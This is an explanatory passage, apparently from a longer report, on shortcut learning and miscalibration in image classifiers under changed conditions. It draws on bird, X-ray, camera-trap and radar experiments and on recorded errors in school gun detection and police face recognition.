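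The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so the experiments are more relevant. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 80% on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. When Hein and colleagues also trained the network to give low confidence on random noise, its average confidence on house numbers, which look very different from the training images, fell to 26%. On photographs of other kinds of objects, which look more like the training images, it stayed at 76%.

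A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding an extra class to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. This doesn't address the vest model's error, because a civilian in a vest closely resembles the training images.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on distorted images whose original labels still applied. They used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Good calibration on ordinary test images usually did not carry over to the distorted ones.

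### Newer vision models

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident on familiar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer network designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. On distorted images they were less accurate, but their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, also fell.

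The newer networks' advantage came partly from two errors cancelling. Distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network, but the newer ones started out underconfident. The advantage also depended on the data. When the researchers adapted the networks to pictures of skin lesions and distorted the pictures, calibration error again rose with classification error. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from earlier training on vast numbers of similar images. A classifier adapted to a small collection of infrared drone footage would probably behave more like the medical networks, though no public test shows this.

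Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran a broader test of 420 models on eight tasks, using real changes such as a different scanner, region or patient population. After such a change, models adapted from foundation models (large networks already trained on very broad data) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. This is compatible with the skin lesion results. Broad earlier training helps, but calibration can still get worse as conditions move away from the training data.

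Vision-language models, which process images and text together, match their confidence to their accuracy better on some benchmarks than on others. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results on ten benchmarks for a model used without further training. Its accuracy was 74.3%, and its expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged 4.43%. The highest ECE, 9.12%, was on satellite images.

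Some of these models also explain their answers and state how confident they are. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that most of the confident mistakes came from the model describing things that were not in the image or misperceiving things that were. It counted any confidence above 40% as high, which is a low bar. The paper also proposes a training method to improve calibration. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested that method and found that it reduced calibration error without tying the stated confidence more closely to the model's reasoning. The confidence depended least on the quality of the model's account of what it saw. So if such a model reports a rifle with 90% confidence, an operator can't assume that the 90% depends on what the model saw.

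### Rescaling the confidence

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Before applying softmax, the developer divides every score by the same number, called the temperature. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the best probabilities on held-out images. A temperature of 2 turns scores of 4 and 0 into 2 and 0, which reduces the confidence from 98% to 88%. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this cut the large network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. But they assumed that the held-out images and the images in use came from the same distribution.

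When that assumption fails, scaling helps less and can even increase the error. On a quarter of the distorted versions of ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues measured an ECE of at least 16.4% without scaling and at least 12.9% with it. On advertising data, where they replaced some entries at random to simulate change, scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling also raised the ECE of one of the newer vision models by 3.4 percentage points on the most distorted images.

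Temperature scaling can't fix the vest model. On held-out images from the training collection, the model's confidence already matches its accuracy, so the best temperature is 1 and nothing changes. If the developer instead chose the temperature using labelled images of the 10,000 people, everyone in a vest would still score above 50% and the model would still flag all 3,065, because dividing two scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the score and could lower these outputs, but the developer would first need a sample of local people whose status was already known.

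Some methods don't need local labels. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled images from the new setting to estimate how strongly a model favours each class, and then corrects for it. Together with an adjustment to the image features, this raised average accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points over the unadjusted model. However, the estimate comes from the model's own predictions. The vest model labels 31% of the population as fighters when the true share is 1%, so any method that took the base rate from its predictions would include the shortcut's error in the correction.

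Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple way to improve temperature scaling. When choosing the temperature, they added about one photograph of a texture unrelated to the task for every ten held-out images. For single models, this gave some of the best calibration after a real change of conditions, though it often worsened calibration on familiar images. Other researchers alter the training itself. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of image distortion. However, Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on artificial distortions may not hold for real changes. That warning matters here because a change in what civilians wear doesn't distort the image.

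### Combining several networks

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. On the distorted ImageNet images, ensembles of ten networks did much better than temperature scaling. Their 75th-percentile ECE across the image sets was 5.3%, compared with 16.4% for a single network. On another image collection, five networks gave most of the benefit. Roschewitz and colleagues also found ensembles among the most effective methods, and got their best overall results by combining models adapted from foundation models.

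Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers the confidence when the networks disagree, as they may about a badly blurred photograph. But separately trained networks can all learn the same shortcut, as they did in Shah and colleagues' experiments. If every network in an ensemble classifies people by whether they wear a vest, the ensemble would still misclassify a civilian wearing one with high confidence.

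### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a detector that estimates how closely an input resembles the training data and withholds the classification if the match is too weak. The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence, while others use the network's internal representation of the image.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested out-of-distribution detectors on a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then gave it pictures of land and water without birds. The detector wrongly accepted 59.89% of these pictures when, in training, the background carried no information about the bird, and 74.39% when it matched the bird 90% of the time. The results varied considerably between the four training runs, but tests with other kinds of images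 showed the same trend. On average, the classifier labelled 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds.

Better detectors helped mainly with the easy cases, images that had nothing to do with birds or landscapes. When the background matched the bird 70% of the time, a detector based on the classifier's confidence missed 47.53% of these images, while one based on the network's internal representation missed only 0.8%. For images of land and water without birds, the same change reduced the misses only from 74.68% to 69.35%, and the best of the five detectors still missed 58.25%. Ming and colleagues also prove that a simplified model can assign any level of confidence below 100% to an input that contains only the misleading feature.

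A civilian in a vest should be even harder for a detector to flag than a birdless scene. The birdless scenes belonged to neither class, so a good enough detector could in principle have detected that the bird was missing. The vest model's training data included 25 civilians in dark vests, so a detector could not measure anything unfamiliar about another one. The proportion of civilians who wear vests has changed, but a detector that examines one image at a time cannot measure that.

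Counting how many people the model flags across the whole population could reveal that fighters are rarer there than in the training data. A list of 3,065 suspected fighters among 10,000 people is plainly wrong if other intelligence suggests there are about 100. But someone has to have that estimate and trust it over the model. A rate of 31% would even look low compared with the training data, where the model labelled half of the images "fighter".

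## What have controlled experiments shown?

The vest example shows how a superficial feature can decide a classifier's output, but its numbers are invented, so they don't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on real images. To measure that loss, researchers train a model on images in which a feature and a label mostly occur together, then test it on images in which they often don't. The best-known experiments use photos of birds, celebrities and wild animals, or chest X-rays. Others use radar images of military vehicles.

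### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, the dataset behind the waterbird example, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of these images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

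The images fall into four groups by bird type and background, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way and measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Their average weights each group by its share of the training images, so it approximates what a developer would measure on held-out images from the same skewed collection. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that collection, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

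A rule based on the background alone would score 95% on that average and 0% in the two rare groups. After one pass through the training images, the network scored close to this rule, with an average of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still got 40% of the worst group wrong in testing. This fits the idea that a network first learns the easy feature and then memorises the exceptions.

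The exact figure depends on how researchers train the network. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) repeated the ordinary training and reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.65%, with a spread of about 3 points between runs. Average accuracy was 98.08% when the groups were weighted as in the training set and 88.09% when all four groups were weighted equally.

A single worst-group figure can also hide variation within the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species in the rare group without changing the backgrounds. Most of the methods it compared then did noticeably worse in their worst group. It used a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels because the original contains labelling mistakes.

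### Hair colour in photographs of celebrities

The correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the experiment on large networks, was already in the data, whereas researchers planted the one in Waterbirds. Of CelebA's 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, which is less than 1%. In the 2019 Waterbirds study, ordinary training on CelebA gave an average accuracy of 94.8% at recognising blond hair and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The 2023 rerun gave 44.89% for the worst group, with a spread of about 5 points.

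CelebA is closer than Waterbirds to the problem of classifying people, because the superficial feature, gender, is part of the person rather than the background, but its results are harder to interpret. A network might do badly on blond men because it uses gender as a shortcut, because it had few blond men to learn from, or both. Researchers can't change the gender of a face as cleanly as they can change the background behind a bird, and gender in a photograph combines many features, such as hair length, make-up and jaw shape. The accuracy figures don't show which of these features the network used.

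For birds and backgrounds there is more direct evidence of a shortcut, since Ming and colleagues' classifier labelled most birdless water scenes as waterbirds.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used photographs from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to be triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. No photographer composes the pictures, so a photographer's habits can't create a correlation.

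The dataset has 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained networks on images from ten of the sites, then tested them on images that the same ten cameras took on other days and on images from nine other sites. All the sites are in one region, so the animals and plants are broadly the same. The table gives the share of images, or of short bursts of images, that the network labelled wrongly.

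| What the network received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Whole images, most confident answer in each burst | 17.7% | 34.53% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped images, most confident answer in each burst | 7.06% | 15.77% |

The error roughly doubled at new sites in every version of the test. Beery and colleagues think the mix of species probably doesn't explain the difference, because the overall mix was similar at the familiar and new sites.

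The background explains only part of the accuracy gap between familiar and new sites. Cropping out most of the scenery cut the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. A crop still contains some of the ground, the lighting and the marks of a particular camera. These all change together when the site changes, so the experiment measures how much accuracy a model loses in a new place but can't identify the shortcut.

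Training on more images from the same sites barely improved accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, although the researchers expected that using many more than ten would help. They also estimated that a network needs about 20 times as many examples of an animal to do as well at a new site as at a familiar one, but this figure is rough because the lines it comes from fit the data loosely.

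The network made some of its mistakes at new sites with high confidence. It labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three images of a burst, with an average confidence of 82%, and labelled another bobcat, which was in an unusual pose, "raccoon" with 84% confidence.

Finding the animals was much less sensitive to place than naming them. Beery and colleagues trained separate networks to draw a box around any animal. These networks scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones on a standard measure that combines how many animals a network finds with how many of its boxes are right. When the researchers took the highest-confidence box in each burst, the scores were about 85% at both. A surveillance system might keep detecting people in a new region while its labels for them became much less reliable, though the evidence here comes from animals.

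The photographs are still used as a test. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with camera-trap images from the Serengeti to study how well models perform when the continent changes, a much larger change than moving to a new site in the same region.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

A model can also learn where an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

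The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The combined figure is higher because most of the patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai and most of those without it were at NIH. In about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH. A model that can distinguish the hospitals can rank all those pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital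 alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the images also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The remaining evidence might lie in how each hospital takes, processes or compresses its images.

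The combined model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 on the Indiana images, which were not used in training. The effect on a screening programme would be larger than that drop suggests. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, 27.9% of the patients the model flagged in the combined test set had pneumonia. In Indiana, the model caught 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 images without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of its flags were correct. Much of that difference comes from the lower base rate, as it did with the vests.

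These results show that a model could use the hospital as a shortcut and that it performed worse at other hospitals, but the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled the images. To isolate the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

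| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from the two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Of the five models, the one trained on the balanced set did worst on the internal test and best on the external one. A developer who chose among them using held-out images from the same hospitals would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the Waterbirds result because the images were real and the number of sick patients was the same each time.

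The Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on 39 cases of pneumonia. The drop also did not occur in every model, since those trained at only one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own hospital, at least within the wide margin of error.

A shortcut of this kind can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images after the experiment. Developers of a military classifier could miss a similar difference between two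 drones' images, particularly if software normalises the images before anyone views them.

### X-rays that reveal the patient

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, asked whether networks could use patient characteristics as shortcuts. They first trained networks to predict those characteristics from the X-ray alone. In images of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure from one hospital, the AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.97 for pacemakers. In two large public collections, the networks identified sex almost perfectly, a task clinicians find difficult. Race was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.66, and the researchers suspect that part of this result came from a correlation between race and age in their data.

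Researchers trained networks to diagnose heart failure from sets of images in which one patient characteristic perfectly matched the diagnosis. They trained other networks on sets of similar size in which the two were unrelated, then tested both on patients among whom they were also unrelated. Networks trained on images skewed by sex had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for those trained on unskewed images. The public collections had no label for heart failure, so the researchers used them to train networks to diagnose pneumonia instead. Skewing by sex reduced the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, in one collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other.

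Skewing the training data by age, obesity, race, marital status or type of insurance also made the diagnosis worse. Pacemakers were the exception: skewing the data by them did not reduce the AUC, even though a network can easily detect them. Few patients had one, so the estimate is too uncertain to confirm or rule out an effect.

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately chose a perfect correlation as an extreme case, and their heart failure test used only 111 patients, so little can be inferred from the sizes of the drops about data with a milder skew. The first part of the experiment is more general. A developer can delete the columns for age and sex from a dataset, but the images may still show both. If the fighters in a military training set were mostly young men and the civilians were a mixture of people, a network could learn to use age and sex even though nobody had labelled them.

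### Men and women in photographs

Unequal accuracy can remain even when the training data contain equal numbers of each group. *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* reports evidence of this from gender classifiers that the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, built in 2019 for its studies of online images. The Center's staff gathered seven collections of labelled face photographs that differed in the people shown, image quality and pose. They made one training set from each collection and an eighth from a mixture of all seven. All eight sets were the same size and had equal numbers of men and women.

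On test images from all seven collections, the models trained on a single collection classified 74% to 82% of the faces correctly, while the model trained on the mixture classified 87% correctly. The mixed model had an advantage because only its training data included every type of image in the test. The result therefore supports training on images like those the system will be used on, but it doesn't show how well the mixed model would do on a new collection.

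In a Pew Research Center experiment, six of eight gender-classification models, including the one trained on mixed data, were more accurate for men, and the other two were more accurate for women. Overall accuracy can conceal a large difference. Pew gives the example of a model that is 76% accurate overall but classifies 93% of men and only 60% of women correctly. Its staff could not fully explain why some models did better on men and others on women.

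Training on equal numbers of men and women removes one cause of unequal errors, but the images of men and women may still differ in pose, lighting, age or anything else a network can learn. In an essay, Pew Research Center describes how a model trained on pictures in which every man wears glasses could learn to treat glasses as a sign of a man. This could happen even if the training set contained as many women as men.

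To find out what their model depended on, the staff also covered parts of a photograph and checked whether the model's answer changed. If covering a man's glasses changed the answer from "man" to "woman", the first answer had depended on the glasses, or at least on that part of his face. Each result applies to only one photograph, and covering part of it makes it unlike anything in the training data.

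The researchers trained more than 2,000 models, so they kept the training sets fairly small, and they warn that systems trained on more data may be more accurate. The models also assign everyone to one of two gender categories by appearance alone, and that label may not match a person's gender identity. Similarly, a person's appearance in war may not show whether they are a civilian or a combatant.

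### Vehicles on radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image by combining the echoes that a moving radar collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful for finding military targets. For more than two decades, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a collection of small radar images sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA. Each image is centred on one ground vehicle, such as a tank, armoured personnel carrier or bulldozer.

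The ground around a vehicle also returns radar echoes, called clutter. In MSTAR, the clutter differs between vehicle types because the images come from a limited range of conditions. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training and test images have similar clutter. A network that uses the ground to recognise the vehicle will therefore do well on the standard test.

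Li and colleagues measured this reliance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Here the two contributors are the vehicle's part of the image and the background. The researchers blank out one part, both or neither, and record the network's score for the correct vehicle each time. The background's value is

½ × [score − score(neither)] + ½ × [score(both) − score(vehicle only)]

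and the vehicle's value follows from exchanging the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 0.1 with neither part, 0.4 with the background only, 0.6 with the vehicle only and 1.0 with both. The background's value is then ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35, and the vehicle's is 0.55. The background accounts for 39% of the total.

*Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a network that learned its features with SimCLR, a standard technique that trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. The network recognised 96.16% of the test vehicles, and the background accounted for 35.3% of the total Shapley value. The test was easy because it used the same vehicle variants as the training set, and the radar's viewing angle differed by only two degrees.

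The researchers then cut the vehicles out of the test images and placed them on backgrounds taken at random from images of other vehicle types. The network's accuracy fell to 54.36%. Guessing among the ten types would give about 10%, so the network was using the vehicles as well as the backgrounds.

Some of that fall may come from the cutting and pasting, which can leave unnatural edges around a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on images with exchanged backgrounds, and it recognised 94.35% of the vehicles in the altered test. The vehicles were therefore still recognisable, although this network had the benefit of training on pasted images. The two networks scored almost the same on the standard test (96.24% and 96.16%), so those scores alone would have given no reason to prefer one to the other.

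Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which traditional classifiers reportedly identified over 99% of the vehicles from the background alone. If that second-hand figure is right, classifiers can identify a vehicle in MSTAR about as well from the ground around it as from the vehicle itself. *A New Causal Inference Framework for SAR Target Recognition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on MSTAR and a second radar dataset, and also reports that they have difficulty with vehicles on unfamiliar backgrounds.

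### Tests on a newer radar dataset

Since so many methods score close to 100% on MSTAR, researchers have looked for a harder test. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a dataset of the same name, which *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes as ten times the size of MSTAR and credits to China's National University of Defense Technology. The dataset has 40 types of vehicle, covering most civilian categories, in five kinds of scene and in varied and more realistic conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* used it to compare 15 recognition methods in seven experimental settings, one of which adds ten types from MSTAR.

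Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, reports that a network with 93% accuracy on MSTAR had 41% accuracy on data derived from ATRNet-STAR, where the vehicles were rotated or off-centre. The paper gives too little reason to trust this result. It describes both tests as using the same trained network and vehicle types, but the results list seven types for the first test and ten for the second. Four of the ten, including the T-72 tank, are not among the first seven, and a network can't output a label that was absent from its training. The paper also attributes ATRNet-STAR to a 2020 report from an American air force laboratory, which doesn't match the dataset's documentation.

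Milligan presents the paper as work in progress, so later versions may resolve these problems. Its general criticism of MSTAR is reasonable even without the 41% figure. When every vehicle sits in the middle of a small, uncluttered image, a high score is weak evidence of how well a system would perform on a battlefield. But if scores dropped because a vehicle was moved or rotated, that would reveal a different weakness from reliance on the background. The swapped backgrounds are much better evidence that systems rely on the background.

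### What carries over to targeting

None of these experiments tested whether a model could tell armed people from unarmed ones, or fighters from civilians. The radar studies are the closest to military use, but they concern vehicles. Applying any of the results to people in a war is therefore an inference, and some results support it better than others.

The weakness of the held-out test should also apply to targeting systems, because it does not depend on whether the images show birds, lungs or tanks. If an army tests a classifier on footage from the campaign that supplied its training data, the classifier could score highly while relying heavily on clothing, terrain or the type of sensor. The sensor deserves particular attention because, on average, nearly three-quarters of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

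The sizes of the errors in these experiments don't carry over to military systems. Researchers chose the 95% correlation in Waterbirds and the perfect ones in the heart failure experiment, whereas the correlations in military training data are unknown. Most of the networks also use designs from the mid-2010s. Newer models with broader training may rely less on the background, though radar and infrared developers have far fewer images to train on than developers of ordinary photo classifiers. A person filmed from a drone may also occupy a tiny part of the frame, and Hermann and colleagues' results with large and small shapes suggest that a network could then depend even more on the background.

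The largest difference between these experiments and classifying people as fighters or civilians is how reliable the labels are. A waterbird or a tank is still recognizable against an unfamiliar background, so researchers know the right answer and can count the mistakes. An image often doesn't show whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, so the label in the test set may itself be wrong.

An experiment closer to targeting would use a drone to film volunteers on several kinds of terrain, each with and without a rifle and with and without a dark vest. Researchers could train a classifier on footage in which rifles and vests mostly appear together, then test it on the rest. This would measure how much a vest interferes with recognising a rifle, but not how often the classifier misjudges who is a fighter, because the volunteers with rifles would not be fighters. Measuring that would require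 images of actual fighters and civilians, identified from evidence other than the images, which would be very hard to collect during a war.

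## What errors have been recorded in camera systems used by police and armed forces?

To show that a superficial feature caused an error, someone would have to change only that feature and get a different output. Researchers can run this test in a laboratory, for example by pasting a tank onto different ground and running the model again. When a system in service mislabels someone, outsiders usually learn only what it reported and what people then did, because the vendor or armed force keeps the model, its training data and often the image private. No public account of the cases below describes such a test. The known facts can still make a learned feature a plausible cause, or rule it out if the output was correct or the mistake began elsewhere.

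### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

In October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, finished a packet of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland and put the empty bag in his pocket. The Baltimore Banner reported that minutes later police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the bag.

The alert came from Omnilert, gun-detection software that Baltimore County's schools installed in 2023. It searches frames from 7,000 school cameras for people and the objects around them, and it had flagged a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff concluded that the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district, whose security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not know it had been cancelled and told the school's police officer, who called the county police.

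Particle News, an aggregator that cites district records, puts the alert at 7:04 p.m., its cancellation by 7:06, the principal's report at 7:17 and the arrival of the police at about 7:23. If those times are right, staff had corrected the software's mistake about 17 minutes before the officers arrived. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) reports that county officials then called for a review of how the school uses the system.

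An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The grip could be a superficial feature if most hands curled around a dark object in the training images are holding a gun. But the bag may simply have looked like a gun in that frame, as the company's reviewers thought. The spokesman said it still looks like one to most people. Allen, who was shown the picture by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

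The system may plausibly have relied on a superficial feature learned from its training data, but nobody has shown this. Omnilert could easily test it by filming people holding the same packet, a phone and a replica gun in turn, with different grips and under different lighting.

The low base rate matters here too, since few people ever carry a visible gun in a school. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes 500 judgements per camera per day, or 3.5 million across 7,000 cameras. If it wrongly reported a gun once in every million judgements, it would raise 3.5 false alarms a day, or 630 in a 180-day school year. If two people a year carried a visible gun past a camera and the software detected both, 2 of the 632 alerts would be correct.

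Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year, and its head of school security told the Banner that the district has had no false positives. He also said he usually sends principals pictures of flagged students, and contacts the parents if, for example, the students were playing with toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count a toy gun as a false positive, which is reasonable if the question is whether the software recognises the shape of a gun, but someone worried about armed police would count it. Charles County sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police, so the same software mistake is less likely to end with a student in handcuffs.

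### Who gets the false matches in face recognition

Police also use cameras to identify people. A face-recognition network turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and the system scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold the operator chose, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

Much of the concern about unequal errors goes back to Gender Shades, a 2018 study led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. It found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did worst on darker-skinned women. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits the study with prompting the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test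 face recognition across demographic groups. In 2019 NIST published results from 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government databases.

Large gaps between demographic groups still occur. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk by Grother (2026), who runs tests of this kind at NIST, gives an example in which the threshold was meant to allow a false match in 1 search out of 500. Searches with photographs of East Asian women produced a false match about 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

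NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes failures to recognise a person from false matches between different people. The failures come mostly from poor photographs, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches differ by group even when the photographs are excellent, because some algorithms give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group than to pairs from another. NIST names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause. NIST says reflections or glasses can in principle cause false matches too, but only in particular algorithms. Matching two strangers because they wear similar glasses would be a shortcut in the strict sense.

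### The British police tests

Britain has published detailed results for a face search system that its police use every day. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, from the German company Cognitec, dates from 2020, and Biometric Update notes that later versions have improved in NIST's tests.

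Researchers at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). They searched for each volunteer among about 180,000 police photographs, which included roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When the volunteer's own picture was in the database and the system could return its best match regardless of score, it returned the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

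The researchers then removed each volunteer's own picture and searched again, so that any match was false. The table shows the share of these searches that produced a false match and the share of ordinary searches that found the right person.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
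| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Press reports concentrated on the row for 0.80, where Black women had almost 100 times as many false matches as white women (9.9% against 0.1%). That ratio is unreliable because the figure for all white volunteers, 0.04%, has a standard error as large as itself, so it reflects very few false matches. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about five (71.6% against 14.9%), but the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. It is much more certain that a difference exists than how large it is, since chance would produce one this large between white volunteers and the others less than once in a thousand tests.

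Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern. At a threshold of 0.80, Black men had false matches in only 0.4% of searches, far less often than Black women and less often than Asian men, who had them in 5.3%. At 0.90, however, the system found only 83.0% of the Black men who were in the database, the lowest share of any group.

Much of the difference arises because the system scored all Asian women's faces as more alike than white women's, so a single threshold for everybody produced more false matches among Asian women. With a separate threshold for each group, it could tell Asian women apart about as well as white women, at least in good photographs. At a threshold of 0.80, it found 99.2% of the Asian women who were in the database and returned a false match for 3.0% of those who were not. At 0.75, the figures for white women were 98.9% and 3.2%.

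Under-representation could cause such a shift. Suppose a network learns to tell apart 10,000 people, of whom 5,000 are white men and 50 are Black women, from the same number of photographs of each person. Recognising that a face belongs to a Black woman rules out 99.5% of the people, whereas recognising that it belongs to a white man rules out only half. Only 0.5% of the photographs then train the network to tell one Black woman from another. It could rely on traits that all 50 share, and would later score two strangers with those traits as similar.

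This is an inference, because the laboratory's report does not describe Cognitec's training data. If it is right, the system had too few examples of some groups and learned something close to a shortcut, using traits of the group in place of traits of the individual. The more familiar kind of shortcut, which relies on backgrounds or cameras, is less likely to explain the gaps, because the researchers photographed volunteers from every group with the same cameras and in the same kinds of setting. Adding photographs of the underrepresented groups to the training data would therefore be a sensible first remedy.

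### From a candidate list to an arrest

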